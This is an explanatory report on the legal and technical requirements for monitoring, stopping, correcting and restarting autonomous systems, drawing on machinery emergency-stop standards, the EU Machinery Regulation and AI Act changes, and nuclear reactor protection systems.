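# Monitoring, correcting and stopping autonomous systems: what laws, standards and control mechanisms require

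## What it means to monitor, correct and stop an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions for some period without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, insulin pumps that set their own dose, algorithms that trade shares, and software agents that operate other programs. Because nobody approves each action, laws and technical standards in many fields require that people be able to monitor such a system while it runs, correct what it does wrong, and stop it. In this report, the overseer is the person responsible for doing this, and an intervention is any human action that changes what a running system does.

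*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two causal roles a person can have in an automated system. The person is a gate if nothing happens without their consent, and a switch if the system goes ahead by default but they can prevent or alter the result. On a well-known scale of automation, the change from gate to switch comes between level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and level 6, where the human has a limited time to veto it. The difference matters when the person is inattentive, because a system that needs approval then stops, while one that doesn't carries on unchecked. Rules on monitoring and stopping mostly concern switches.

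### The oversight loop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a control loop. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, and decides whether to intervene. Any intervention changes the system, and the overseer sees the change in the next round of monitoring. Each part can fail separately. Monitoring works only if information reaches the overseer in time and the overseer notices it among everything else on the screen and reads it correctly. Intervention requires permission, skill, and an available action that would reduce the danger.

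Stopping a system includes confirming that the stop took effect. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts a 2013 incident at Holland Park station on the London Underground, when an electrical fault filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm and it worked, but nobody told them so and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track.

The other step is deciding whether to restart. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred the aircraft from flying in March 2019. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after a software change, new pilot training, regulatory review and recertification. The agency had issued the order before the accident investigations finished and set no date for the fleet's return. It let the aircraft fly again once the manufacturer and airlines had shown that they had removed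 the risk. Perez interprets the episode as a designed sequence of detection, halt, investigation, fix, validation and conditional return. The whole loop is therefore to observe, judge, intervene, confirm the effect and decide whether to restart.

### Overriding, stopping, correcting, withdrawing

People use "stop" and "correct" loosely for acts with quite different reach. The table separates these acts using Gaube and colleagues' example of a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in head scans. The last row is an addition to their example.

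| Intervention | What it changes | What it leaves as it was | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | One output or action | The system, which keeps running | A radiologist rewrites one report |
| Stop | The operation of a system, or of part of it | The fault, and identical systems elsewhere | The clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions |
| Correction | The system itself, lastingly | Harm already done | The developer retrains the model |
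| Withdrawal or recall | The product's availability, or its use by those who already have it | Under withdrawal alone, every copy already delivered | An authority orders the vendor to take the tool out of use |

Overriding a system's output can hide the need to correct the system itself. A radiologist who rewrites every tenth report without telling anyone protects those patients but leaves the fault in place for the next hospital. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight of patterns across many cases, and expect real-time overseers to report to systemic ones.

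Legal names do not always match these categories, and what the law calls a recall may in substance be a correction. In December 2023 the US road safety regulator announced a recall of about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. As Perez notes, no cars were taken off the road. Tesla remotely sent them new software with extra warnings for inattentive drivers and tighter limits on the feature.

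### The safe state

Stopping a system helps only if it ends up in what engineers call a safe state, in which it no longer endangers anyone. The term appears throughout the technical standards. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the international standard for automatic shutdown systems in process plants, sets requirements for equipment that operators can trust to "achieve or maintain a safe state". The EU AI Act also requires that high-risk systems be able to come to a halt "in a safe state" but, as Perez points out, never defines the term.

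A bench saw hardly needs a defined safe state because it is safe without power, but other machines become dangerous when someone switches them off. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a study of remotely driven vehicles, borrows two useful definitions. A fail-safe system responds to a fault by giving up its function and moving to a well-defined condition that keeps it in a safe state. A fail-degraded system keeps working below its normal performance while remaining in a safe state. Engineers also use the term fail-operational for systems that must keep working through a fault.

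*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) treats continued controlled flight as the right response to a drone's hardware fault, for example by flying a six-rotor drone on four rotors or returning to base. The hazardous state is an uncontrolled crash, and the design target is fewer than one such crash per ten million flight hours. In the paper's model, the risk depends mainly on the share of faults that the onboard safety monitor catches, so reaching the safe state depends partly on monitoring. Walking robots pose a similar difficulty, because a biped falls over when its joints lose power. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore examines which postures still allow a given emergency behaviour to bring the robot to rest at acceptable risk.

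Moving a system to a safe state can also be dangerous. The survey *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires a vehicle's stopping manoeuvre to respect every safety limit throughout, and warns that the manoeuvre might itself cause a collision if other road users behave unexpectedly. The order that grounded the 737 MAX addressed the same problem by allowing aircraft already in the air to complete their "soonest planned landing".

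A stopped system can look safe and later become dangerous if its safety depends on something that must keep running. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes set to hold it without help from the air brakes. A fire broke out in the lead locomotive that night, and firefighters cut its fuel and electrical supply, as railway instructions directed. This left no running locomotive to feed the air brakes, which gradually lost pressure. The train, which had been standing still for hours, rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed forty-seven people. The instructions took no account of the train's need for a running locomotive to stay safely parked. Perez observes that the Canadian regulator's response concerned how to secure a train after it has halted.

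Designers also have to plan for an overseer who does not respond. A system's fallback is what it does by itself when it fails, exceeds its limits or gets no reply. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) requires a robot that tries and fails to hand control to a person to remain in a safe state and alert the operator. Similarly, the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898 required a driver whose train set off a warning charge on the rail, and who then saw no further signal, to treat the absence of a signal as a danger signal.

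### The timing condition

An overseer with good information, full authority and a working button can still be too slow. The condition is simple to write down:

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(halt) < *t*(harm)

Here *t*(harm) is the time until the harm would occur if nobody acted. The process industries call this the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the time from the failure to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act.

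Suppose an automated cart is moving at 2 metres per second towards a worker 6 metres away, so it will reach the worker in 3 seconds. The alert takes 0.5 seconds, the overseer needs 2.5 seconds to understand it and press the button, and braking takes another second. The cart would need 4 seconds to stop, which is 1 second too long, and the brakes only begin to act as it reaches the worker.

| | Harm arrives after | Alert | Person | Braking | Cart halts after | Margin |
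|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 3 s | 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 1 s | 4 s | −1 s |
| Half the speed | 6 s | 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 0.5 s | 3.5 s | +2.5 s |
| Warning at 10 m | 5 s | 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 1 s | 4 s | +1 s |
| Automatic stop | 3 s | 0.5 s | none | 1 s | 1.5 s | +1.5 s |

(The sum is a little strict for anything that brakes, because a slowing cart arrives later than one at full speed. It errs on the safe side.)

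Running a system more slowly delays any harm and shortens the time the brakes need. It also constantly reduces output, so it is the remedy operators have most reason to resist. Regulators nonetheless rely on it. Perez points out that physics determines how long a train needs to stop and no rule can shorten that time. But a rule can set a speed limit or a minimum distance between trains so that they can still stop in time.

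The earlier a sensor has to give warning, the weaker its evidence and the more often it will raise a false alarm. Early warning can also run into practical limits. The 1898 rules required the guard of a stalled train to walk back along the line at least three-quarters of a mile to lay warning charges for the train behind. As trains grew faster, the guard had to walk further, until the method became impractical. Radio and lineside telephones took over part of the work, as did a wire that the crew clips across both rails. The wire makes the signalling system register the track as occupied and automatically turn the signals to danger.

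An automatic stop removes human response time, the largest and least predictable part of the time it takes to stop a system. People exercise their judgement earlier, when they choose the threshold that triggers the stop. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for any driver to correct, although a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. In nuclear plants, the choice between person and machine is a formal design question. An older edition of the American Nuclear Society's standard ANS 58.8 gave requirements for determining whether an operator may perform a particular safety action or an automatic system must.

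All of these figures can change over the life of the system. A valve that handles dirty fluid, for example, closes more slowly each year. Dearden's *Specifying SIF Response Time* therefore advises designers of automatic shutdowns to start with a response time short enough to stay within the process safety time even as it grows, possibly at an increasing rate. The same caution presumably applies to people, who may not respond on a dull night shift as they did in training.

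A model's accuracy may decline over weeks as the world changes, so operators need to know how often to check it. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) gives the longest expected time without intervention as *T* = *B*/*μ*, where *B* is the remaining safety margin and *μ* is the rate at which drift uses it up. A margin of ten percentage points of accuracy, shrinking by two points a week, lasts five weeks, so a monthly audit would catch the decline in time but a quarterly one would not. The formula assumes steady drift. Where random fluctuation dominates, typical times grow with the square of the margin instead, and an average is no longer a reliable guide.

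### What gives a requirement its force

Four kinds of document can require a system to have a stop function, which halts the system when a person or a sensor triggers it. The documents differ in what happens to a company that ignores them.

A statute is an act of a legislature and binds everyone within its scope. A regulator's rule or order is also binding, but only within the powers a statute gives the regulator, and a court can set it aside. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The department then withdrew it and issued another to the same effect.

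Technical standards are written by committees of experts, often at private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and are voluntary by default. *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems* (Borson and Xu, 2022) groups voluntary standards with agency guidance as persuasive but not binding. However, a statute may make a standard compulsory, an insurer may demand it, or a court may use it to judge whether a manufacturer took reasonable care. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, EU law presumes that its product meets the corresponding legal requirement. A manufacturer that takes another route must show compliance without that presumption. Guidance has less force than standards. It explains how a regulator interprets the law or describes good practice, and departing from it does not by itself break the law.

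Laws, technical standards and industry guidance can all apply to the same piece of equipment. For plant control and alarm systems, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) lists the regulations on major accident hazards and workplace safety, then technical standards, then industry publications on alarm design. Documents with less legal force tend to be more detailed. A statute may require that operators be able to stop the plant safely, while the time limit in seconds appears in a document that no legislature has voted on.

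Binding rules can also be either prescriptive or performance-based. A prescriptive rule specifies the means, down to the icon on a button, so compliance is easy to check, but the rule becomes outdated easily as technology changes. A performance rule specifies the result and lets the manufacturer choose the means, so it still applies when the technology changes. "Come to a halt in a safe state" is a performance rule, but compliance is hard to judge unless "safe state" is defined.

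### Questions for comparing the rules

Borson and Xu argue that autonomy will not get a body of law of its own. Self-driving cars will fall under the law of cars, and diagnostic software under the law of medical devices, so that the same engineering demand, such as a fail-safe mode, turns into different legal duties in each field. If they are right, comparing these duties requires questions that do not depend on the field. Perez supplies four, which he puts to AI laws and AI incidents as well as to older machines:

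- What can be stopped, at which point, how fast, and with what damage on the side?
- Who may stop it, and against whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to permit or oblige someone to intervene? (This evidence, or the event that supplies it, is the trigger.)
- Whose knowledge counts: that of any bystander, or only that of a qualified expert?

Passenger alarms on trains show why the second and fourth questions need separate answers. On current carriages, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, the same alarm alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or carry on to a platform where people can get out. The passenger can report a problem in either place, but has the authority to stop the train only at a platform.

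Lac-Mégantic and the 737 MAX suggest two further questions:

- What is the safe state, and can the system hold it without power or attention?
- Who may restart the system, and on what proof?

Perez finds that current provisions on stopping AI systems almost entirely neglect the conditions for restarting them. If a rule omits those conditions, whoever controls the system decides when to restart it, and that is usually the party that loses money while the system is idle.

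## Emergency stops on machines and robots

The rules for industrial machinery cover restarting as well as stopping. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the international standard for emergency stops. It applies to every machine, whether driven by electricity, compressed air or hydraulic pressure, except hand-held machines and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

### What ISO 13850 requires

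One human action, such as hitting a red button, must be enough to trigger an emergency stop. The stop must work at all times and override all other operations in every operating mode. It must not interfere with other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person.

The stop must also stay in effect after whoever pressed the button lets go. The button therefore latches, and no start command works until someone releases it. Releasing it must not start the machine, and restarting takes a separate command. The separate command protects anyone the person at the button cannot see, such as a colleague who has climbed in to clear a jam. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), the previous edition, lists manual reset and mechanical latching among its changes to the 1996 text.

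After an emergency stop, a person has to decide whether to restart the machine, and the machine's instructions must tell that person to inspect it before resetting the button. How thorough the inspection is depends largely on the manufacturer and the factory.

ISO also requires designers to build the stop so that nobody has to weigh its consequences before pressing the button. The designer must consider those consequences in advance and choose how hard the machine brakes and in what order its parts shut down. Some parts may have to keep running. For example, a magnetic chuck holds a steel workpiece in place while a machine grinds it, and the piece could fly off if the emergency stop cut the magnet's power.

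An emergency stop button normally stops the whole machine. On a long production line, stopping everything could create new dangers, so designers may divide the line into sections with separate buttons. People must then be able to tell which section each button stops. If a standard for a particular type of machine departs from ISO 13850, that standard takes precedence.

Manufacturers may not use an emergency stop in place of guards or other safeguards. An emergency stop button works only if someone notices the danger and presses it, while a fence protects people even when no one is paying attention.

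### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop by what happens to the power.

| Category | Power to the motors | A machine it suits | Permitted as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | A small belt conveyor, which friction halts almost immediately | Yes |
| 1 | On while the machine brakes, then off | A centrifuge, whose heavy drum would otherwise spin for minutes | Yes |
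| 2 | On during and after the stop | A robot arm that holds a part still while a worker measures it | No |

The choice between stop categories 0 and 1 depends on the risk assessment. Category 0 depends little on the control electronics, which may have failed. Category 1 halts a heavy rotating mass much sooner, but only if the motor drive still responds. Designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, even if the machine is still moving. Category 2 is unsuitable for emergencies because it leaves the motors powered, so a fault could set the machine moving again.

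### The Davis station escalator

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. His clothing caught in the steps and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about twelve people walked past before someone called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes after the fall.

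Escalators in Massachusetts come under their own safety code, but this button had the main features that ISO 13850 requires. Using it took a single action and required no expertise or permission. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* quotes the transit authority as saying that anyone can press the red button in an emergency. The escalator could have stopped within seconds of someone pressing it, so almost all of the delay was in the human response.

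Some riders did try to help, so indifference doesn't fully explain what happened. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Perhaps the riders at Davis station did not think of the button or did not know they could use it. The local prosecutor was still investigating when Elevator World published its report.

On 31 July 2026 the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. This time another rider hit the emergency stop and she escaped with a hand injury, according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider was just ahead of her. By then the first accident had received wide publicity, and the neighbouring City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) had advised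 riders to look for the stop buttons as they approach an escalator. Two incidents are too few to show whether the publicity or the advice made a difference.

If everyone can stop a machine, someone may press the button for no good reason, and Perez points out that the sudden halt can itself injure riders. On industrial machines, a shroud around the button can prevent accidental presses, but any such safeguard may also make the button slower to press in an emergency.

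### Stops that a sensor triggers

Because people may not react in time, machine builders rely first on protective stops, which a guard or sensor triggers without a human decision. For example, a robot stops when someone opens a gate or breaks a light beam. Unlike emergency stops, protective stops are part of ordinary work, and a robot may make dozens of them a shift as workers bring in material.

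The conditions for restarting also differ. After a protective stop, the machine must stay at rest until it is safe to continue, but a person has to confirm this by hand only if the risk assessment calls for it. If a light curtain covers an opening too small to climb through, the machine may be able to resume once the worker withdraws a hand. A gate that someone can walk through and close behind them needs a reset button outside the fence, in a place with a clear view of the danger area, because the machine could otherwise start with that person inside.

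A sensor must also be far enough from the danger for the machine to halt before anyone reaches it. ISO 13855 sets out how to calculate this distance. Its current edition, published in 2024, uses the formula:

*S* = *K* × *T* + *D*(DS) + *Z*

Here *S* is the minimum distance between the sensor's detection zone and the danger, *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, and *T* is the total time from detection to standstill. *D*(DS) allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it detects them. *Z* covers any further supplements, such as one for measurement error.

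For a walking person, *K* is 1,600 millimetres per second. If the machine halts 0.4 seconds after the person crosses the beam, the person covers 1,600 × 0.4 = 640 mm in that time. If the allowance for an outstretched arm is 850 mm and no other supplement applies, the beam must be at least 640 + 850 = 1,490 mm from the danger.

| | Time to halt | Distance walked | Reach | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
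| As designed | 0.4 s | 640 mm | 850 mm | 1,490 mm |
| With worn brakes | 0.6 s | 960 mm | 850 mm | 1,810 mm |
| If a colleague must press a button | 2.9 s | 4,640 mm | 850 mm | 5,490 mm |

The second row shows that a beam at 1,490 mm would be 320 mm too close once the brakes have worn. The last row adds the 2.5 seconds that the overseer needed in the earlier example of the cart. The protected area would then have to extend about five and a half metres from the machine, which few factories have room for, and even that distance assumes an attentive colleague. The calculation also assumes that people walk, so it gives less protection to someone who runs.

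### The EU Machinery Regulation

EU law makes many of the ISO standards' requirements compulsory. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, sets the safety rules that machines must meet before manufacturers may sell them in the EU. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The Regulation does not cover weapons or most road vehicles.

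The technical requirements are in Annex III, which describes three kinds of stop. A normal stop brings the machine safely to rest and then cuts the power to its drives. The stop control must take priority over the start controls. An operational stop leaves the power on, much like a category 2 stop, so the machine must monitor and maintain its standstill. The emergency stop requirements closely follow ISO 13850, including the rule that releasing the button may permit a restart but must not cause one. Annex III describes emergency stop devices as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".

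Guards and sensors therefore provide the main protection. Opening an interlocked gate must trigger a stop. If someone could reach the moving parts before they come to rest, the gate must also stay locked until the danger has passed. If part of the interlock is missing or faulty, the machine must stop or be unable to start.

Where several machines work together, their stop controls must also be able to halt any related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself after a stoppage if this creates no hazard, but after an emergency stop a person must first release the emergency stop device.

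### Machines that change their own behaviour

A machine that learns may behave differently after the manufacturer has tested it. Annex III therefore has special requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour develops in the intended way.

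The control system must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". A robot arm that learns to sort parcels faster may find a better grip or a shorter path, but it may not swing outside the area the manufacturer fenced off. Neither operators nor the machine may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. One way to meet this requirement is to keep the limits outside the learning software, for example in a separate monitor that cuts the power when the arm moves too far or too fast.

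Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its "safety related decision-making process" and keep it for one year. These records could show why a robot failed to stop for someone, but their only purpose is to let the manufacturer demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The provision does not give injured workers access to them.

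Annex III also provides that "it shall be possible at all times to correct the machinery" in order to maintain its inherent safety. This is a design requirement, so it does not oblige anyone to make a correction, and it does not specify who must be able to make one. If only the manufacturer can change the software, a factory could be left with a faulty machine when that manufacturer goes out of business. Until someone corrects a fault, people have to rely on stopping the machine. Another provision requires that nothing prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command.

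### Supervising machines that move by themselves

Annex III classes driverless warehouse trucks as autonomous mobile machinery. Where relevant, it requires such machinery to have a "supervisory function" through which a person can follow it from a distance. This is defined as "remote non permanent surveillance", so the supervisor need not watch all the time, but the function must alert them to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require intervention. This fits another Annex III requirement, that designers avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which people do poorly.

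When the function is active, the supervisor must have "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. The supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, not to steer it through its ordinary work. This limit presumably keeps someone who sees only a camera picture from creating new dangers.

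The supervisor may give these commands only when he or she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. Read literally, this condition also applies to the stop command, so a supervisor who lost the camera picture could no longer stop the machine remotely. The condition makes sense for starting a machine, but there is no obvious reason to require a view of the machine before stopping it.

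Other provisions reduce this risk. The machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive, and its control system must perform the safety functions by itself even while the supervisor is giving orders. The machine must also work in an area enclosed by guards or sensors, carry sensors that detect people, animals and obstacles, or both. In practice, these safeguards protect a worker who steps in front of the truck, and the supervisor handles situations that develop more slowly.

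The general rules on stop controls do not apply to travelling. A separate chapter sets requirements for braking. It also requires a machine that a driver operates by remote control to stop automatically if, for example, it detects a fault in a safety-related part or receives no validation signal within a set time. The provision on automatic stops does not mention autonomous mobile machinery, so manufacturers of such machinery have to rely on the broader requirement that a failed wireless connection must not create a hazard.

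### Legged robots

Most of these rules assume that a machine stays upright without power. A walking robot may fall when its power is cut, so a category 0 stop can create a new danger. Annex III requires that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation and that machines be stable enough not to fall over. If a machine's shape does not make it stable enough, the manufacturer must provide a way to anchor it, which works for a lathe but would prevent a robot from walking around a factory.

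A category 1 stop is more suitable, because the robot could kneel or sit down before it loses power. But if kneeling takes 2 seconds, a person walking towards the robot covers 3,200 mm during the stop, five times as far as in the earlier example. A robot 1.7 metres tall could also fall on anyone within about 1.7 metres of it.

The manoeuvre also depends on the joints and balance software, which may have failed. Leaving the robot standing under power has the same weakness, and it is a category 2 stop, which does not qualify as an emergency stop. For now, the most dependable protection is to keep people out of the robot's reach, but many companies want legged robots because they can work where people do.

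Annex III accepts that the state of the art may not allow every machine to meet every objective, in which case the manufacturer must come as close as possible. For legged robots, this leaves much to the manufacturer's judgement, though a dedicated standard could narrow it. In 2025 ISO was in the early stages of drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. To be useful, the standard will have to specify which posture counts as a safe state and how far away people must stay while the robot reaches it.

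### Machinery and the AI Act

Some machines already use AI for safety, such as a camera system that recognises people and triggers a protective stop. Under the original EU AI Act, such a system could count as high-risk and come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws. The AI Act still determines which AI systems in machinery are high-risk, but its detailed duties for those systems no longer apply directly.

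The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are binding measures that the European Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

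The European Union justifies the move in the law's preamble by citing the risk of overlapping rules, the specific nature of machinery and the need for simplification. According to EUROGIP, the practical benefit is that a manufacturer should not need separate assessments of an AI safety component under the AI Act and of the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. There is also an engineering argument for the move. The time a camera takes to recognise a person is part of *T* in the distance formula, so an assessor cannot judge the camera's safety without knowing how quickly the machine brakes.

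The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects to the change. In Social Europe, it describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so the emergency brake does not engage. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The ETUC warns that machinery will have no equivalent AI-specific rules until the delegated acts apply, and that nobody yet knows how fully those acts will include the AI Act's safeguards.

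The two-year gap would exist even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, so they would not have protected the forklift driver any sooner. The move to Section B did make that date less certain, because the duties would have applied automatically under Section A but now depend on the Commission completing its delegated acts in time.

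The Machinery Regulation's own requirements for self-evolving systems, including the recording of safety decisions, will apply from January 2027, which partly answers the ETUC's complaint. But if the forklift's software stopped learning before it left the factory, it arguably does not count as self-evolving, and the driver in the ETUC's example might still find no record.

During the transition, manufacturers may follow standards written for the AI Act, and their AI systems will then be presumed to meet the relevant parts of Annex III. The ETUC replies that standards can explain how to meet legal requirements but cannot add protections that the law leaves out. The standards are also late, which the Omnibus gives as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

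The ETUC's strongest point is that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. According to the Omnibus's own preamble, manufacturers can build AI checks into their existing risk and quality management. For products that stay in Section A, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where product law gives equal protection. Lawmakers could have dealt with overlaps in machinery the same way. The ETUC attributes their decision not to do so to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

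The unions also worry that a narrower definition of "safety component" could leave AI braking systems out of the high-risk category. The new definition covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure endangers either. An emergency brake that detects pedestrians seems to qualify. Products that manufacturers sell as driver assistance will be harder to classify, because the preamble excludes systems intended solely to assist the user and leaves the provider to define the intended purpose.

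The list of AI Act duties that the delegated acts must reflect omits Article 26's requirement that deployers assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For AI in machinery, an employer's duty to train the people who watch and stop the machines will therefore have to come from workplace safety law.

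## Shutdown systems in nuclear and chemical plants

A melting reactor core or a cloud of toxic gas can harm people in nearby towns, and a fence around the equipment would not protect them. Nuclear and chemical plants therefore rely on automatic equipment that shuts the process down before it becomes dangerous. Nuclear engineers call this equipment the protection system, and chemical engineers call it the safety instrumented system. It is separate from the control system, which keeps temperatures, pressures and flows at the levels operators want. In normal operation, the shutdown equipment only takes measurements, and it acts when one of them crosses a limit.

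### Why protection is separate from control

If a plant's control and shutdown systems share a sensor, a single fault can both create a hazard and disable the protection against it. Suppose a shared temperature sensor sticks at a low reading. The controller adds heat, and the shutdown system does not act because it receives the same low reading.

Some arithmetic shows how much a shared part can cost. Suppose a chemical reactor has two layers of protection against overheating: an operator who responds to an alarm, and an automatic shutdown. The operator fails 1 time in 10 and the automatic shutdown 1 time in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, both layers fail together 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 time in 1,000. Now suppose both layers depend on one sensor that fails 1 time in 50. They always fail when the sensor does, and 1 time in 1,000 when it works:

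1/50 + (49/50 × 1/1,000) = 0.02098, or about 1 in 48

| Arrangement | Both layers fail about |
|---|---|
| Sensors that never fail | 1 time in 1,000 |
| A separate sensor for each layer, each failing 1 time in 50 | 1 time in 284 |
| One shared sensor, failing 1 time in 50 | 1 time in 48 |
| The same shared sensor, with an automatic shutdown ten times as reliable | 1 time in 50 |

A company would gain almost nothing by buying a better automatic shutdown, but adding a second sensor would make joint failure about one-sixth as common.

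Digital equipment makes it easier for systems to share parts without anyone noticing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns that common networks, controllers, power supplies and display stations can reduce the independence that a plant's safety analysis assumes. However, the NRC accepts in its guidance that most research reactors and similar facilities that generate no electricity can be safe enough without separating their systems, because they pose little risk to the public.

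### How a reactor trips

A reactor trip is a rapid shutdown of the nuclear chain reaction. In a typical pressurised water reactor, four separate sets of instruments, called channels, measure quantities such as neutron levels, coolant pressure and temperature. Each channel compares its readings with fixed limits and signals a trip if a reading crosses one. When two of the four channels signal a trip, the trip logic opens the circuit breakers that supply the control rod drives. This cuts the current to the electromagnets holding the rods above the core. The rods drop into the core within a few seconds and absorb neutrons, so the chain reaction dies away.

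No motor has to start for this to happen, and a power cut to the drives has the same effect as a trip signal. In boiling water reactors, the rods enter from below, so water stored under pressure pushes them up.

Voting is a compromise between missing real dangers and acting on false signals. The table assumes that each channel misses a real danger 1 time in 100 and gives a false signal equally often, and that the channels fail independently.

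| Channels that must agree | Real danger missed | Trip without cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

False trips are frequent when a shutdown system has only one channel, or when either of two channels can trigger a shutdown alone. They cost money, strain the plant and may tempt staff to bypass the system. A fourth channel lets technicians take one out of service for testing while the other three still protect the reactor.

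If all four channels run the same faulty software, they may all miss the danger, in which case voting among them gives no protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. One remedy is a backup that works on a different principle, such as simple analogue circuits behind a digital system. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that design criteria for such backups vary between countries and that there was no consensus on how much diversity is enough. The NRC's draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025) also lets applicants argue case by case for other measures, for instance by showing that a common-cause failure is very unlikely or would do little harm.

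### What the US rules require of reactors

The basic rules are in Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Criterion 20 requires the protection system to act automatically, so that the reactor's safety does not depend on an operator's reaction time. Under Criterion 21, no single failure may disable the system's protection, and technicians must be able to test the system while the reactor is running. The appendix treats several failures with the same origin as a single failure, for example when one fire burns through two cables.

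Criterion 23 requires the protection system to fail into a safe state, or another state that the designer has shown to be acceptable, if it loses power, becomes disconnected or is exposed to fire, steam or radiation. Falling control rods are the classic way to meet this requirement.

Criterion 24 requires the protection system to be separate from the control system, but the two may share a component if the protection system would still meet every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence after that component failed or was removed. A reactor with four channels can lose a shared sensor and still meet these requirements because three channels remain. The chemical reactor in the earlier example had only one sensor, so none would remain.

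Other criteria cover the loss of equipment that a trip normally relies on. Criterion 26 requires two independent ways of controlling the chain reaction, based on different principles, in case control rods stick. In pressurised water reactors, the second is usually boron dissolved in the coolant. Criterion 19 requires equipment outside the control room that can shut the reactor down promptly if staff have to leave it.

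IEEE 603, a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets more detailed requirements. It began as a voluntary document, but the NRC has incorporated the 1991 edition into its regulations, so plants must follow it where those regulations apply it. The NRC proposed adding the 2018 edition in December 2025 (NRC, 2025) and still described this as a proposal in a follow-up notice in January (NRC, 2026).

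IEEE 603 requires the redundant parts of a safety system to be independent of each other, and the safety system to be independent of everything else. It also requires controls that let operators start each automatic protective action by hand, using few steps and as little equipment as possible. Once a protective action has begun, automatically or by hand, it must run to completion. The equipment may not return to normal just because the reading that triggered the action has recovered, and someone must deliberately reset it. Otherwise, a brief dip in pressure could open a cooling valve and close it again before enough water had entered.

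These provisions make it easier to start a protective action than to end one, because an unnecessary trip loses about a day of electricity, while interrupting a trip may result in the loss of the reactor. IEEE 603 still allows deliberate operator action, since protective equipment can start by mistake and too much cold water can damage a hot pressure vessel.

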